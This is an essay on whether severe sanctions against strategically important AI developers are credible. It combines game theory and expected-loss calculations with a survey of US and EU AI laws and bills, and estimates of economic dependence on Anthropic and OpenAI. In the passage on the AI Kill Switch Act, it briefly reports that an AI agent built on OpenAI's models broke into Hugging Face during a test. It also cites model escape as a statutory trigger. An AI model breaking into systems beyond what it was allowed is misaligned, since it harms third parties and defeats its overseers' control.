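# Are severe sanctions against strategically important AI developers believable?

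## What makes a severe sanction believable?

Governments control dangerous industries partly by threatening penalties, and lawmakers have begun to do the same with companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The penalties usually form a scale, with warnings, orders, ordinary fines, added supervision and short suspensions at the lower levels. The top sanction is the most severe penalty a regime provides, such as revoking a company's licence, halting its work indefinitely or imposing a fine large enough to ruin it. A penalty of any size deters a company only if the company expects it to follow a violation. A sanction is credible when the government would still choose to impose it after a violation, despite the harm that punishing the company would cause.

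This condition is easy to meet with most businesses. A restaurant that poisons its customers loses its licence, and customers can go elsewhere. The condition is harder to meet with some AI developers, because they supply armed forces, account for a large share of the economy's investment and count as national champions, meaning companies whose success the government treats as a national interest.

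Suppose a regulator discovers that a strategically important developer released a model that had failed a legally required safety test, then hid the result. The law lets the regulator revoke the developer's licence. But military analysts use the company's models to sort intelligence reports, and thousands of firms use them for customer service, programming and accounts. Revocation would stop all of that within days. It would also eliminate jobs, frighten the company's lenders and please foreign rivals. Economists would call the harm to people other than the offender collateral damage. And closing the company would not undo the violation.

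Discussions of severe sanctions often conflate three questions: whether the law allows the sanction, whether the state can carry it out, and whether the government would choose to do so. A lawyer can answer the first from the statute. The second depends on whether the agency has the evidence and staff to win in court, and whether it could stop the company from running the same models from another country. Even with the legal power and practical ability to impose a sanction, a government can still decline. A company's lawyers will know this when they advise the board on how much a rule is worth obeying, so a statute that looks severe may have little effect on conduct.

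### Threats that the threatener would rather not carry out

The theory of credible threats grew out of nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and deterrence, Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a declaration that, if the other side misbehaves, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. He used "warning" for the easier case, in which the speaker would want to act anyway. For example, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

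Most regulatory penalties are warnings in this sense. An agency that finds a breach usually gains by fining the company, because the fine does the public little harm and shows other companies that the rules are enforced. Threatening to revoke the licence of a developer the army depends on is a threat in Schelling's strict sense, because the government would suffer from carrying it out. Such threats can work, but only if the threatener has bound itself to act or has made sure it will want to act when the time comes. Schelling listed several ways to do this, including staking one's reputation on the outcome, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the decision to an agent who is rewarded for punishing and does not suffer the consequences.

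He also warned against leaving room for judgment. If the limit that triggers the punishment is vague, the threatened party will see that both sides will want an excuse to avoid the punishment once the limit has been crossed. A rule against "unreasonable risk" from an AI model leaves far more room for judgment than a rule against releasing a model before an outside test, although the release itself may do no harm.

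Comparing the harm to the company with the harm to the state does not settle whether a sanction is credible. Schelling rejected that test for threats in general. A driver can threaten to smash his new car into an old one, and the threat succeeds if the other driver believes him, even though he has more to lose. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, also sets out to disprove the claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than its maker. A government may therefore credibly threaten a sanction that would hurt the country more than the developer, provided it would gain still more by acting. A sanction that would destroy the company at modest public expense may lack credibility if the government would gain nothing from using it.

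The German economist Reinhard Selten turned the idea into a step-by-step test. Suppose a developer decides whether to comply or violate, and if it violates, the government decides whether to revoke its licence or relent. Relenting would leave the government 10 units worse off, through lost authority and bolder violations later, while revocation would leave it 50 units worse off. One possible outcome is that the government announces revocation for any violation and the developer, believing this, complies. Neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory. But it is an equilibrium only because the developer complies and the government never has to carry out the revocation.

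Selten's method starts from the last move and works back. Once the developer has violated, the government compares 50 with 10 and relents. The developer foresees this and violates. Of the two outcomes, only this one is "subgame perfect", meaning that every player's plan remains the best one in every situation that could arise, including situations the plans are supposed to prevent. Selten introduced the concept in 1965 to exclude odd behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches, according to the abstract of *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. When Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, Mäler said in *Award ceremony speech* that such threats are often empty because the player has no interest in carrying them out. Mäler named dealings between private agents and a government implementing an economic policy as one field where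 the work mattered.

Governments face such decisions more than once. Even if revoking one licence badly hurts the government, it may frighten every other developer into obedience, and that future benefit should be counted too. Selten's "chain store paradox", which Econlib uses to introduce subgame perfection, raises a difficulty with this argument. A chain with shops in many towns faces a new competitor in each town, one after another. It would like to start a ruinous price war against the first to scare off the rest. In the last town, however, nobody remains to scare, so the chain will not fight there. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the second-last town is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

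Most people find the conclusion of the chain-store paradox too strong. It depends on everyone knowing which town is last and what a price war costs the chain, and regulators rarely face a known last case. Still, the paradox is relevant to frontier AI. A bank regulator or tax office deals with thousands of firms, so a harsh sanction against one can be worthwhile because it deters many others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a sanction against one has few others to deter, and if each is as hard to close as the first, the others may doubt that the regulator would do it again.

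### Why a sensible government goes back on its word

Even a government that is neither weak nor short-sighted can make empty threats. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government with an agreed aim and full knowledge of the effects of its actions still gets a worse result by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a plan fixed in advance. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which Kydland and Prescott received, presents this finding as the article's key insight. It is usually called the time-consistency problem, or time inconsistency, because the best plan today stops being the best choice once people have acted on it.

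Their example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. Nobody would build there if the government could be relied on never to build dams. But people know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the army's engineers follow with dams and levees. Neither the people nor the government acts foolishly, because building the dams is the right choice once the houses are there.

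In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's model, people anticipate the government's second decision, so it affects what they do in the first period. By the time the government makes that decision, the first period is over, and the government no longer takes that effect into account. Kydland and Prescott concluded that the problem is the lack of any mechanism to make later policymakers consider how their choices affect earlier expectations. They added that the problem arises even if people can only partly predict policy.

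Punishment fits the model closely. The threat of revocation is useful before a violation, when it can still change the company's mind. Afterwards, revocation can only cause harm and do whatever it does to deter later violations. Dependence on a large AI developer also resembles building on the flood plain. Ministries and firms that expect the government to keep the developer running have little reason to keep a second supplier ready. Each one without a backup strengthens the case for keeping the developer running, just as each house on the plain strengthens the case for the dam.

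Economists' standard remedy is a rule that binds the later decision. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, from rules that specify in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. The easier it is for the government to set either kind of rule aside, the less it helps. For example, a legislature that writes automatic revocation into a statute can usually pass an exemption as soon as one is needed.

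### The sums on each side

Two conditions put all this in a form that one can calculate with. The first describes the state. After a proven violation, it punishes if

V > D

where V is the value that the state sees in punishing and D is the part of the collateral damage that the state itself bears. V includes the effect on other companies, the authority of the law, public anger at the offender and any further danger that the sanction prevents. D includes lost military capability, lost tax revenue and the political price of unemployment and broken services. In the game above, V was 10 and D was 50. Who decides makes a difference here. An agency whose only task is safety may count little of the damage to the army, while a president will count nearly all of it.

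V also depends on what the company did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no system of governance can prevent all risk, and that regulators therefore find it hard to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures. A developer with decent procedures might reasonably expect lenience after a single bad release, but one that had engaged in years of deceit might worry about a severe sanction because its failure was not isolated.

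The second condition describes the company, on the assumption that it weighs only money. It complies if

p × q × S > g

Here g is what the company gains by violating, p is the chance that the authorities detect and prove the violation, and S is what the company loses if the sanction is imposed. The carry-through probability, q, is the chance, as the company sees it, that the government would impose an available sanction after a proven violation and keep it in force. The company cannot see the government's V and D exactly, so q links the two conditions by being largely the company's estimate of how likely V is to exceed D.

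Suppose a developer would gain 2 billion dollars by skipping a required safety measure, and losing its licence would cost it 100 billion. It thinks the chance of detection is one half, and the chance that the government would revoke its licence after detecting the violation is q. Its expected loss is 0.5 × q × 100 billion, or 50 billion times q, which exceeds the gain when q is above 4 percent. Even if the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the government would let it keep its licence after detection, its expected loss is 5 billion dollars, which is more than it would gain.

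Schelling reached a result of the same form by a different argument. If the only available punishment is too terrible for the purpose, he argued, one can scale it down by threatening only a chance of it. Someone who needs tear gas but has a grenade can threaten a small probability of using the grenade. Suppose the other side gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying without punishment and minus X if punished. A threatened chance of punishment then deters if it is greater than 1/(1 + X). This is the company's condition when detection is certain, since 1 + X is the difference in payoff between escaping punishment and being punished. In the licence example that difference is fifty times the gain, so the threshold is 2 percent. Halving the chance of detection doubles the threshold to 4 percent.

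He also showed why a threatener might want the chance of punishment to be small. The threatener has to carry out a threat, and bear the loss from doing so, only when the threat fails. Suppose the government values compliance at 1, would lose 20 by punishing, and knows that one developer in ten will violate regardless of the threat. On average, threatening certain punishment gains it 0.9 per developer from compliance and loses it 2 from punishing violations, which is worse than making no threat. If the government instead punishes violations with a probability of 2 percent, the average loss shrinks to 0.04.

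### How far the 4 percent reaches

So a small chance of ruin can deter, and the threat may be useful even if a government would probably spare a national champion. How reassuring this is depends on the other numbers. The table keeps the loss from the sanction at 100 billion dollars and varies the rest.

| Gain from violating | q needed if detection is 50% likely | q needed if detection is 10% likely |
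|---|---|---|
| 2 billion dollars | above 4% | above 20% |
| 10 billion dollars | above 20% | out of reach |
| 40 billion dollars | above 80% | out of reach |

In the cells marked "out of reach", even certain punishment after detection would not outweigh the gain from a violation. Gains that large are possible in this industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a legal and economic analysis of insurance for frontier AI, argues that for many AI start-ups falling behind competitors is the most pressing threat to survival, and that they give less weight to rare liabilities. If obeying a safety rule means losing the lead, and losing the lead means a forced sale, then the gain from violating the rule approaches the value of the company. S cannot exceed that value, because owners with limited liability can lose no more than the company is worth.

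In Schelling's calculation, the party making the threat commits to a lottery with known odds and lets the result decide whether the threat is carried out. Governments do not decide on licences by lottery, so the 4 percent has to come from the company's real doubt about what ministers would do. Even a small doubt can deter the company if the sanction is severe enough. But if the company supplies a model that the army cannot replace within two years, and the defence minister has said so in public, that doubt may disappear. In that case q would be zero, and no increase in S would make the threat effective.

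Raising S can even be counterproductive. Schelling remarked that a threat is too large only when its size makes people stop believing it, since a successful threat does not have to be carried out. The features that make a sanction ruinous for an AI developer often make it painful for everybody else too. A fine that the company pays from its profits leaves its services running, whereas revocation takes them away from every hospital, bank and military unit that relies on them. As S rises, D rises too, and q falls.

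Deterrence depends on the product of q and S. Suppose the developer from the example faces a fine of 5 billion dollars and thinks it 90 percent likely to follow a proven violation. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 billion, or 2.25 billion, which is slightly more than the 2 billion it stands to gain, so it complies. If it instead faces revocation, with a loss of 100 billion and a carry-through probability of 3 percent, the expected loss is only 1.5 billion and it violates, even though the penalty is twenty times larger. Doubling a sanction strengthens deterrence only if the company's estimate of the probability that it will be imposed falls by less than half.

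The company also has some influence over these numbers. Schelling noted that a party who expects a threat can weaken it beforehand, for instance by sharing the risk with others. A developer may seek a role in military planning or in the payment systems of large banks purely for the revenue, but winning that role still raises D and so lowers the chance that anyone will close the developer.

Regulators can usually choose from a range of penalties. The best-known scheme for combining them is the enforcement pyramid, published in 1992 by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls it arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. The regulator starts at the base, where it talks to the company and appeals to its sense of responsibility. If the company keeps refusing to cooperate, the regulator moves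 up through warnings and fines towards suspending its licence and, at the top, revoking it. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the gentle methods to work better when backed by severe ones, so the threat of revocation must be credible even though many cases never come near it.

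## Which severe sanctions can AI developers face, and which are proposed?

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union lets a government revoke a developer's right to operate. Existing AI laws provide the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, mainly reporting duties and fines, but not the top, because developers need no licence that a regulator could revoke. The closest existing sanctions are a European power to demand that a company withdraw a model from the market and two American powers, written for exports and government purchasing, that can cut a developer off from customers. Bills in Congress would add emergency shutdowns, and a few proposals would require permission to release a model or to run an AI company.

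General company law contains an older power of this kind. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers. To use this power against an AI developer for breaking a safety rule, the attorney general would have to persuade the court that the violation is such an abuse.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing. To enforce the standards, it considered a supervisory authority that could punish violations and a licence that developers would need before releasing a frontier model, or possibly before training one. The American states that have since passed laws on frontier models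 require reporting but not a licence.

### What the AI laws in force allow

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As the lawyer Tam explains in *United States*, a survey of the new rules, the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, written plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents. It also bars them from making materially false statements about those risks or departing from their own published frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation, for a civil penalty of up to 1 million dollars depending on its severity.

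New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027 and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed SB 315, which adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

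Under California's SB 53, a developer that released a model after it failed a safety test and hid the result could be sued over a false statement and, if it lost, fined up to a million dollars for each violation. The law would not stop the developer from selling the model.

Fines under the European Union's AI Act are much larger. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, withholds documents or blocks an evaluation. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

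Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to request that a company restrict access to a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A company that ignores the request faces the same fine of up to 3 percent. A developer that withdrew its model would lose its European customers but could still sell elsewhere.

### Stopping a model without an AI law

The US government has two broader powers that need no AI statute, and it used both against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2026. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose the requirement through a general rule or by notifying a single company in writing that a particular product now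 needs a licence.

If the department treats access to a model as an export, a developer that serves customers over the internet has to screen out every foreign user or close access for everyone. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down" two Anthropic models. The department can impose a licence requirement for national security or foreign policy reasons, even if the developer has committed no violation. The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, so a developer has few ways to overturn a licence requirement quickly. Wilful breach carries up to 20 years in prison.

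The other power lets the government exclude a company from its supply chains. If a supplier presents a supply-chain risk, which the statute defines as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, the defence secretary can keep it out of purchases for sensitive military and intelligence systems and direct contractors not to use it as a subcontractor. The secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify committees of Congress. A related 2018 law extends exclusion orders to civilian agencies and lets the company challenge them in the federal appeals court in Washington.

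Supply-chain exclusion is a poor tool for punishing a safety violation. A domestic developer that hid a test result has not obviously exposed anyone to sabotage by an adversary, so a court might reject an exclusion order. The order would also cover only government business, so private hospitals and banks could keep buying from the company.

### Shutdown powers in the bills

Tam notes that by late November 2026 none of the federal proposals for stopping dangerous models had become law. But Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI.

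The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or stop their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train. A system offered to others is covered only if it also earned its operator at least 500 million dollars in the previous year. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would reach 2 million dollars a day, or 20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

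The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that a company offers to third parties, but this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

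A more detailed shutdown procedure appears in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan also introduced in July. The bill's ordinary penalty for failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not reporting a critical incident is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. The U.S. attorney general can sue for the fine, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the developers' reports.

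An emergency order is a more severe sanction than the fines. It lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if the model threatens to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping its developer's control.

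The secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and, in an emergency, can come without advance notice. It lasts at most 45 days. During that time the developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, but a court can suspend it only on constitutional grounds. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

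This procedure protects the public from a dangerous model but does not punish the developer for what it did. If a developer lied about a model's dangers and then repaired the model, the secretary would have to lift the order, leaving only the daily fines as punishment. The time limits also favour the company. Unless renewed, the provisional and final orders together can last no more than 135 days, so the shutdown ends if the secretary does nothing. This matters because the carry-through probability, q, depends on the government keeping a sanction in force as well as imposing it.

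The bill would require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee every year, with a penalty of 10,000 dollars a day for operating without a current statement. It also does not license developers, and it contains no procedure for refusing or revoking the statement. It would license independent verification organisations, the outside assessors that the very largest developers would have to hire. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if, for example, the assessor lost its independence from the industry.

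Whether a developer should expect a penalty also depends on who can seek it. A state attorney general, who can sue for the ordinary fines, is not responsible for the army or the national economy. Emergency orders depend on the secretary of commerce, and only the US attorney general can enforce them in court. The president can dismiss both officials and has the most reason to consider the collateral damage. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an export licence requirement imposed for that reason would be unenforceable.

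As introduced, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Trahan revised the bill in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, still consider the revised bill less prescriptive than its two main rivals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

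Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. It has the same thresholds of 50 people and 1 billion dollars, but it requires approval from a federal judge in Washington before a shutdown. Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to halt a model, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would need this approval even after determining that the model posed an imminent risk, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

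Requiring a judge's prior approval would protect developers from an administration that used the power for political ends. It would also make a shutdown less likely, because the judge could refuse a request but could not start a case that the department preferred to avoid. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the draft's test is foreseeable risk, so the government would not have to wait for harm on that scale.

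Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticised the draft. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he points out that it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, even though the company's leaders had called for stronger rules. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further, with independent safety testing and government authority to block models found unsafe.

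### Proposals that would require permission

Two of the newer bills would let the government intervene before a model causes an emergency. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Jacobs said it would combine civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the later discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

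The draft's most severe power, which lets the secretary issue halting orders, would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would lack much of the routine supervision that might catch the problem earlier.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would carry out the assessments. A regulator could then sanction a developer by withholding approval from a new model. This would harm the public less than a shutdown, because hospitals and companies using the old model would keep their service, though the developer may fall behind competitors.

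Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, proposes licensing AI companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress, and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Of the American proposals, this is the closest to a revocable right to operate. But Congress would decide renewals for the largest companies, and its members' constituents include those companies' workers and customers.

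Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most far-reaching proposal in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. The pause would apply to all developers, including those that had broken no rules, so it would not be a sanction in the sense used here.

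The table compares the main existing powers and proposals. For the two bills with daily fines, the trigger is that of the emergency order.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Strongest measure | Review or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general sues | Missing reports, false statements, breach of own framework | 1 million dollars per violation | Court decides the case |
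| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general sues | Breach of safety and reporting duties | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | Court decides the case |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of a provider's duties | 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros; market withdrawal | Court of Justice |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | Licence needed for foreign access | Very limited court review |
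| Supply-chain exclusion | Defence secretary or other federal officials | Risk of sabotage by an adversary | Loss of government business | Written findings; court challenge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Serious incident with a covered system | Shutdown; 20 million dollars a day for defiance | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Shutdown; 10 million dollars a day for defiance; prison | Hearing, then federal court in Washington |
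| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above the damage threshold | Shutdown | Judge's approval comes first |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Secretary of commerce | Unacceptable or immediate danger | Blocked release or halting order | Testing by government evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Planned release of an advanced model | Refusal of approval | Independent assessment |
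| Jayapal's charter framework | Congress, or a new authority for smaller companies | Application or ten-year renewal | No right to operate | Decision returns every ten years |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, through the law itself | AI beyond human intellectual capabilities | Permanent ban; general pause | Pause ends with federal regulation |

### The fines compared with revenue

How much these fines hurt depends on the company's size. A large developer with revenue of $70 billion a year would take in about $192 million a day.

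| Maximum fine | Compared with revenue of 70 billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| SB 53: 1 million dollars for one violation | Half a percent of one day's revenue, paid once |
| FRONTIER Act: 1 million dollars a day | Half a percent of daily revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act: 2 million dollars a day | 1 percent of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an order: 10 million dollars a day | 5 percent of daily revenue |
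| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order: 20 million dollars a day | 10 percent of daily revenue |
| EU AI Act: 3 percent of turnover, or 2.1 billion dollars | Eleven days' revenue, paid once |

Several violations at once would multiply the American fines. The European fine may be smaller than it looks, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's turnover has tripled since then, a 3 percent fine equals only 1 percent of its current turnover.

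None of these fines would deter the developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain 2 billion dollars by skipping a safety measure and had an even chance of escaping detection. Even if the government were certain to punish a proven violation, the penalty would have to exceed 4 billion dollars. At 1 million dollars a day, the fine for a single violation would take 4,000 days, or about eleven years, to reach that amount. The European maximum of 2.1 billion dollars would also be too low.

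The fines are better suited to enforcing duties that cost little to meet. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident on time may cost a developer far less than a million dollars, in which case even a modest chance of paying the fine makes neglecting the duty more expensive than complying.

The authorities could easily see if a developer defied an emergency order by keeping a public model running. But a model that brings in more than 20 million dollars a day after running costs would earn more than the highest daily fine. For that case, the FRONTIER Act adds penalties that a company cannot treat as a running cost. Once the attorney general shows that someone has violated an order, the court must issue an injunction or similar order requiring compliance. Anyone who wilfully violates the emergency order, or directs others to do so, faces up to ten years in prison.

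## How much do governments depend on the leading AI developers?

For the leading American developers, D, the damage a severe sanction would do to the state itself, could be very large. Closing one of these companies might frighten investors and lenders, cut off thousands of business customers, disrupt military and intelligence work, and help China catch up. But the best-known figures about the industry measure how much money flows through it, and the state's loss if a single company stopped could be much smaller.

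Anthropic's figures are the best confirmed because the company went public in November 2026 and had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports the updated numbers. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from its own statements, such as a letter from its head of global affairs to the White House (Lehane 2025), and from press reports cited in a US senator's letter to the company (Warren 2026). For capital spending, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) adds up the results of four technology companies that build data centres.

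| Figure | Amount | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Over $210 billion, up 84 percent in a year | July to September 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Planned capital spending by the same four | $720–740 billion | Whole of 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Anthropic's revenue | $33.2 billion, about half of it in the last three months | January to September 2026 | Mint |
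| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing | About $895 billion | November 2026 | Mint |
| OpenAI's revenue | $20 billion a year | End of 2025 | Warren |
| OpenAI's spending commitments | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | January 2026 | Warren |
| People using OpenAI's products each week | Over 800 million | October 2025 | Lehane |

Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace to cover its commitments, so its suppliers are counting on rapid growth. Even a sanction that left existing models running, such as refusing to approve a new one, could hurt suppliers by slowing that growth.

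### Investors and lenders

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Commerce Department's first estimate. Investment in information-processing equipment rose 37.4 percent (*US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Boston 25 News). The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) that AI explains almost all the growth in investment and that stock-market gains are driving consumer spending. He concludes that a collapse of the AI boom would leave the economy vulnerable.

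The investment figures overstate how much American output depends on AI, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. When a company buys an imported chip, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to gross domestic product. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. A later estimate put total growth for the quarter at 4.3 percent. A sudden fall in chip orders would reduce American investment far more than American production.

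A president may worry more about share prices. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*). It had set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Revoking its licence could wipe out most of that value, and many of the people who lost money would be voters.

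The market has recently absorbed some very large losses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in a day in October after disappointing results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion a week after the resignation. But both losses were smaller than Anthropic's total value, and neither came from a government decision that investors might expect to be repeated against another company.

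Borrowing spreads the risk to people who own no AI shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. These companies have other businesses that can help repay the debt, while specialised data-centre companies have less other income to draw on. By late 2025 OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, and Warren's letter names CoreWeave as one that borrowed heavily to do so.

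Some of the industry's loans use Nvidia's chips as collateral, which the lender can sell if the borrower stops paying. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, explains how trouble at OpenAI could spread. Other companies are buying chips partly because they fear being left behind. If OpenAI got into trouble, that fear would fade and chip orders would drop. The chips would then lose value and no longer cover the loans they secure. Singh suggests that perhaps half of the capital spending that was lifting American growth at the time could stop.

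Singh's figure is a rough guess from an interview, and a company in business trouble differs from one being punished. When a developer cannot pay its bills, investors doubt whether AI is profitable at all. If a developer loses its licence for hiding a test result, its customers still want AI models, and its rivals would need chips to serve them. Lenders should lose less in that case, unless they conclude that other developers will lose their licences too.

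If Anthropic closed, some of its suppliers would lose both a customer and an investment. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, TSMC and three other chipmakers put $26 billion into Anthropic in a private sale of shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of them also have large contracts to supply it, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay on OpenAI's political strategy, Leicht argues that such deals give powerful companies a reason to plead for the developer's survival. Google's interests are less clear, because it also competes with Anthropic and could win some of its customers.

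### Customers, soldiers and spies

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. So did over 30 percent of the Global 2000, a worldwide list of large companies. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) takes both figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. A shutdown would therefore affect companies across the economy, but $100,000 is a small bill for companies that large. Some may rely on Claude for essential work while others are still trying it out.

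How badly a customer would suffer from losing access to a model depends on what it uses the model for. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, where a programmer who loses one assistant can switch to another the same afternoon, though the new one may be worse. But a bank that has built a model into its fraud checks has to rewrite its instructions for the model, test the replacement and perhaps satisfy its own regulator before it can switch.

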